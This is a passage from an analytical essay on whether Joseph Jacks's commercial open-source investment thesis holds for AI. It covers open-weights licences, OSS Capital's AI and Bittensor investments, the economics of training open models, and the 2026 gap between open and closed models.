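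Changing Llama's licence alone would not satisfy OSI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Meta provides inference code for the models but no training code. A post on OSI's forum, *Case-in-Point*, lists what else Meta would have to publish, including its data-processing code and the provenance of its data.

OpenAI, by contrast, released gpt-oss under a fully open licence but disclosed very little about it. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), OpenAI describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. That is far less information than OSI requires.

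The two models are harder to place in an earlier scheme by Sid Sijbrandij. Sijbrandij (2023), in *AI weights are not open "source"*, worked with Meeker's input to sort AI licences into five categories, which he applied separately to code, weights and data:

- **Proprietary:** nobody may use the material without explicit permission.
- **Collaborator:** approved groups may use it non-commercially under a confidentiality agreement. Meta's first LLaMA release was his example.
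- **Available:** anyone may use it, but not commercially.
- **Ethical:** commercial use is allowed, but the licensor forbids certain fields or behaviour.
- **Open:** the licence meets the Open Source Definition.

This scheme fairly describes gpt-oss as having open weights and proprietary data. Llama 3.1 comes closest to "ethical" because Meta allows commercial use and forbids certain behaviour. But that label is too favourable, because the limit on large companies protects Meta from competitors and has no obvious ethical purpose.

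Jacks discussed Llama 3.1 on Changelog in July 2024. The show's description mentions Meta's "generosity" and puts "open source" in quotation marks, but that wording is the programme's, not Jacks's. Llama 3.1 clearly fails his firm's standard, because its limit on large companies breaks the non-discrimination principle that Meeker had endorsed a year earlier.

OSS Capital's preferred term, "open weights", has caught on. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), from the analyst firm RedMonk, applied the G7 tiers to 40 models whose weights were available. Half were Open Weights AI, half were Weights Available AI, and none qualified as open source. RedMonk concluded that "open weights" would become the standard term by default. OSI might not describe the outcome that way, but it worked with the G7 on the tiers for three months.

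### Whether weights can be an open core

By OSS Capital's reasoning, a company that publishes only weights has published no source code. If it has no other open technology at its core, it lacks the "given Open-Source technology" that Jacks's definition requires, and he should call it closed core. Meeker notes that nearly all AI developers train their models with open-source software, but using such software does not satisfy the definition, because the developers of closed models use it too.

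Jacks could extend the definition to companies that depend on open weights. This would suit a business that builds its product on another developer's model. For example, such a company might never have existed without gpt-oss, and it could keep running and fine-tuning its copy if OpenAI lost interest. A company built on Llama 3.1 would still not meet the definition, because of the model's licence.

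The extension is less convincing for the company that trains the model. Much of what a COSS company gains by being open comes from outside programmers who repair the project and send their changes back. People who fine-tune a model usually end up with a separate model, and they cannot inspect the training run that produces the developer's next version. The Open Source Initiative says that open weights limit outside contributions to "superficial fine-tuning". That understates what fine-tuning can do for the hospital with its discharge notes, but it is roughly right about how little the original developer gets back.

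A developer could invite deeper contributions by also releasing its training code and data. RedMonk names two examples from non-profits, AI2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. It left both model families out of its sample because they were not competitive with the models it tracks.

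## Whether the thesis holds for companies that build AI

Jacks extended his thesis to AI and crypto in *Open Source Is Eating Software Faster Than Software Is Eating the World* (2024), a talk at the WordPress conference WordCamp US. By October 2024, OSS Capital listed six AI investments: Liquid AI, Stability AI, Nous Research, Tracel AI, Aitomatic and Bittensor.

Tracel AI fits the older thesis best. It develops Burn, an open-source framework for building neural networks, which outsiders can read and repair like any other code. OSS Capital co-led its $3 million seed round, according to F4 Fund. Liquid AI, Stability AI and Nous Research are harder to fit to the thesis because they train their own models.

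### Three companies that train models

Liquid AI came out of MIT and builds efficient models that can run on devices as well as in data centres. SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $37.6M to build ‘liquid’ neural networks* (2023) reported that OSS Capital and PagsGroup led the seed round, at a valuation of $303 million. Jacks's published reason for investing, quoted by Duke Capital Partners, was that the company combined insights from biology, physics and other sciences; he did not mention openness. StartupIntros puts Liquid AI's total funding at $294 million. In a job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff* (February 2026), the company said it worked with businesses in consumer electronics, cars, life sciences and finance.

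The Org's *Joseph Jacks* lists Jacks as a 2022 pre-seed investor in Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) reported that by November 2023 the company was exploring a sale while investors pressed it over its finances. New investors and a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, took over in mid-2024. That December, Akkaraju told Fortune (2024) that the company had no debt and that its business, now focused on licensing and paid access to its models, had "triple digit growth". He would not disclose revenue.

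In August 2026, Stability AI (2026) announced another $76 million from investors including Electronic Arts and the three largest record companies. It had recently released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of open-weight music models, and also sells creative tools and professional services. The backers it named do not include OSS Capital. Rescue financings often shrink earlier investors' stakes, so Stability AI's recovery may not have been a good result for Jacks.

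Both companies have limited free commercial use of their weights. Liquid AI's licence for its 2025 LFM2 models set the limit at $10 million in annual revenue, and Stability AI's 2024 community licence set it at $1 million. Such limits are a sensible way to make larger customers pay, but they break the same non-discrimination rule as Llama 3.1's licence and affect far more companies than Meta's limit of 700 million users.

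Nous Research is closer to Jacks's model. OSS Capital and Distributed Global led its $5.2 million seed round in January 2024, according to CypherHunter. The company trains open language models and also makes Hermes, an AI agent that users can run on their own computers. A hosted version costs $20 to $200 a month, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). Charging for hosting is a familiar way to make money from open software, and the product here is an agent rather than a set of weights.

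In July 2026 Nous was finalising a funding round of at least $75 million at a $1.5 billion valuation. Fortune (2025) had reported a $1 billion valuation, but it was for a crypto token Nous had not yet launched, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### How Bittensor works

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people for AI work in its own token, TAO. It consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work. A subnet that answers chat prompts, for example, would work roughly like this:

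1. The subnet's owner pays a fee in TAO to register it and decides how to judge the answers.
2. Participants called miners answer prompts using their own computers.
3. Other participants, called validators, score the answers.
4. The network issues new tokens and gives more of them to the miners with better scores.

Not every subnet produces AI. In *VCs are pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into Bittensor*, Schwartz (2024) describes one that pays miners to predict the S&P 500 stock index.

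Large validators used to decide how much new TAO each subnet received. Since an upgrade in February 2025, each subnet has had its own token, and traders influence each subnet's share of new TAO by buying and selling those tokens. Fintech Blueprint counts 128 subnets.

As with Bitcoin, the supply of Bittensor's token, TAO, is capped at 21 million, and the rate of issue halves about every four years. In *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer*, Weiss (2025) reports that the first halving, on 15 December 2025, cut issuance from 7,200 TAO a day to 3,600. At that day's price of $272, the new rate was worth about $357 million a year, or roughly 13% of the value of all TAO in circulation. The network can therefore pay miners without having any customers. Existing holders bear the cost, because each new token reduces their share of the total.

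### Jacks's case for Bittensor

In January 2024 Jacks announced that OSS Capital would commit $25 million to Bittensor, about half the size of one of its funds. According to Buteau, the money was for grants, start-ups, validators, subnets and long-term holdings, and Jacks planned to stay for more than ten years. He also hired a partner, Sami Kassab, to work on Bittensor. Kassab has since left to run a fund devoted to the network.

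Jacks gave his reasons to the crypto news site The Block in *The Funding* (Khatri, 2025). He said that rival projects had raised hundreds of millions of dollars and produced far less than Bittensor, which had "raised zero dollars from venture capital". His main example was Chutes, a subnet that runs AI models for customers and had processed nearly 2 trillion pieces of text within a few months. Jacks thought Chutes would be worth $10 billion to $15 billion if investors valued it like Anthropic or Mistral.

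The claim about venture capital is narrowly true but misleading. Bittensor did not sell tokens to investors before its launch, but the venture firm Polychain incubated the project in 2019 and held about $200 million of TAO by 2024. The valuation of Chutes is even weaker, because it is based on the amount of text processed rather than revenue. If new tokens pay for much of the computing, a subnet can attract heavy use by charging less than its service costs to run.

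Supporters also point to Ridges, a subnet for coding agents. Grayscale's *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving* reports that a Ridges agent beat Anthropic's Claude 4 on coding benchmarks. That is a technical achievement for a small team, though Claude 4 is now several generations old. Grayscale sells a TAO investment product, and according to Jacks, its parent company was the largest TAO holder in May 2025. Tekin Salimi, whose fund dao5 also holds TAO, told Khatri that the biggest risk was that subnets would fail to find a market. He said some subnets must become profitable enough to survive without subsidies from new tokens.

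Jacks also has a personal stake in the outcome. His company Latent Holdings runs subnets, and TAO Daily's *TAO Synergies Appoints JJ as Advisor to Digital Asset Treasury Strategy* reports that he advises a listed company whose business is holding TAO.

TAO performed poorly up to the end of 2025. The total value of the tokens in circulation fell 27%, from about $3.7 billion in April 2024 to $2.7 billion in December 2025. The price of each token fell by a larger percentage because the network kept issuing new ones. OSS Capital's return depends on when it bought, and two years is a small part of a ten-year plan.

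### Whether a token network fits the definition

Bittensor is a network rather than a company, so it is not a COSS company, but the businesses built on it easily fit the definition. Manifold Labs, for example, builds computing infrastructure for Bittensor and depends on one particular open technology, as Jacks requires. OSS Capital led the company's $10.5 million Series A in 2025.

In 2018, Jacks included decentralised networks among his four business models, but he described them as sending part of each user's payment to the developers of the open-source projects involved. Bittensor mainly rewards miners for their results. Its presentation to the Oklahoma Senate (2023) says that the network "only measures outputs" and does not consider which models miners use. A miner could presumably win rewards with a closed model, and the developers of an open model have no automatic claim on what others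 earn with it.

By 2024 Jacks was speaking to TechCrunch about "commercial open source networks and startups", which suggests that he had widened the category. He had said that OSS Capital invests in companies, not in open source, but a fund that holds TAO owns part of the network. The fund has no shares and no right to any subnet's profits, so it gains only if demand for the token rises.

Bittensor is not entirely free of central control. According to an unsigned critique on the site Own Your Mind, the project's foundation validated every block of transactions, and the network halted in July 2024.

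### Where models differ from software

Jacks's case for software assumes that open code stays useful for years and that outsiders help maintain it. Models go out of date much faster. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, less than four months later. In *Open Source AI Business Models & Brand Moats*, mhdempsey describes open-model developers as spending heavily on a public good that users will soon replace with a newer one. Developers must therefore keep paying to train new models to stay competitive.

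Outsiders can do little to reduce that bill, because people who fine-tune a model rarely give its developer anything to use in the next one. Outside programmers do improve the software that runs models, but that helps every developer, including those whose models are closed.

Free users also cost a company more when it hosts an AI model. Another download of a free database costs its maker almost nothing, but a hosted model needs computing power for every answer, so a free tier becomes more expensive as more people use it. Users who run the weights themselves spare the developer that cost, but they don't pay the developer either.

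When a company releases its model's weights, rival hosts can sell access to the model without paying to train it. One such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion pieces of text a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026). That is twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. Cloud providers similarly sell open-source databases that other companies developed, but those companies don't have to rebuild their product from scratch every few months, as AI companies do.

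Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on training, and customers spend $500 million a year on its model across all hosts. If each sale leaves a 40% margin after the cost of computing, the developer needs $250 million in sales to pay for training. It must therefore win half the market to break even, before salaries and other costs. The required share equals the training cost divided by the margin on all paid use, and it changes quickly with the assumptions:

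| Change to the example | Training cost | Paid use, all hosts | Margin | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $500 million | 40% | 50% |
| Competition lowers the margin | $100 million | $500 million | 25% | 80% |
| Paid use doubles | $100 million | $1 billion | 40% | 25% |
| The next model costs twice as much | $200 million | $500 million | 40% | 100% |

A closed developer with the same costs would keep all $500 million in sales and have $100 million left after training. An open developer that captured a fifth of the paid use of its model could match that only if openness increased paid use fivefold, to $2.5 billion. That might be possible if Jacks is right that open technology creates far more value than closed technology, but he has offered no evidence that openness increases paid use of models this much.

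### What an open-model company can sell

Control over data is the best reason to choose open weights. Meeker told Stanford Law School that some people would reject any model that runs on someone else's computers, however good it is. AI Central adds in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* that a company running its own copy does not have to worry about the developer raising prices or withdrawing the model.

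But the customers who want this most are also the most likely to host the model themselves, so the developer has to sell them something else, most obviously support. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones, and 23% cited difficulty deploying, hosting or scaling open models. A company could earn money by solving these problems, much as Red Hat does with Linux, although Red Hat shares the cost of developing Linux with others.

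Customisation has a similar weakness. AI Central notes that a company can adapt a model to a specialised task within hours on a single powerful chip. That makes open weights attractive, but it also means many customers will not need the developer's help.

Falling costs help AI developers less than they seem to, because if prices fall as fast as costs, a developer's revenue shrinks unless use grows even faster. Mozilla found that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's quality had fallen about 60-fold in 45 months, and customers gain from this. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek instead raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, but any rival host with the weights could undercut it.

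The strongest reply is that the money will come from tools and applications. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) answers Dean Ball of OpenAI, who argues that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models. Stout points out that Linux was free, yet Android and much of cloud computing were built on it as value moved to other products. Nous's paid agent and Stability AI's creative tools follow this pattern.

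I find one difficulty here that the Linux comparison hides.

A company that sells tools does not need to train its own model, because it can build on Kimi or DeepSeek for free. The argument therefore supports investing in businesses that use open weights much more strongly than investing in those that produce them. Large companies can afford to give models away to sell chips or cloud services, but a start-up usually has no other business to pay for training. Meeker told Stanford that it is "a really big question" whether any AI business model is sustainable.

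### Open and closed models in late 2026

Open models are now close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each open model's benchmark score and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The lag varies with the task. Barry finds a longer delay in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models take half as long to catch up with the first closed model of each new era as they did in the previous era. But closed developers keep improving their models in the meantime. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend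 on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. He doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

Chinese companies lead in use as well as quality. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and that Chinese developers built seven of the eight. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, the figures support Jacks's belief that open technology spreads, but they also suggest that the companies he funded are not the main beneficiaries.

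Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open weights, released a closed model called Muse Spark in April 2026. Most US venture money in the first half of the year went to two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios notes that both have greatly increased their revenue since early 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap models first alarmed their backers. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion.

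Open weights have wide support in the industry. In July 2026, more than 230 companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Liquid AI and Nous Research signed it, but Stability AI did not. The signatories also include OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, and hosts such as Fireworks, which profit from weights that others paid to train. Their support shows that many businesses want open models to exist, but not that developing them is profitable.

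Regulation could damage the thesis even if the economics are good. OSS Capital raised the possibility of a government ban in 2023, and Meeker still opposes detailed government control. Stout argues that a ban on open weights would be regulatory capture, protecting a few American companies from competition. The best counter-argument is that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. The industry letter concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* opposes spending political effort on a ban now, but expects governments to impose one after the first serious misuse. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. A narrower rule against Chinese models might help Liquid AI and Nous by removing their strongest open competitors, though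 it would hurt start-ups that build their products on Kimi or DeepSeek.
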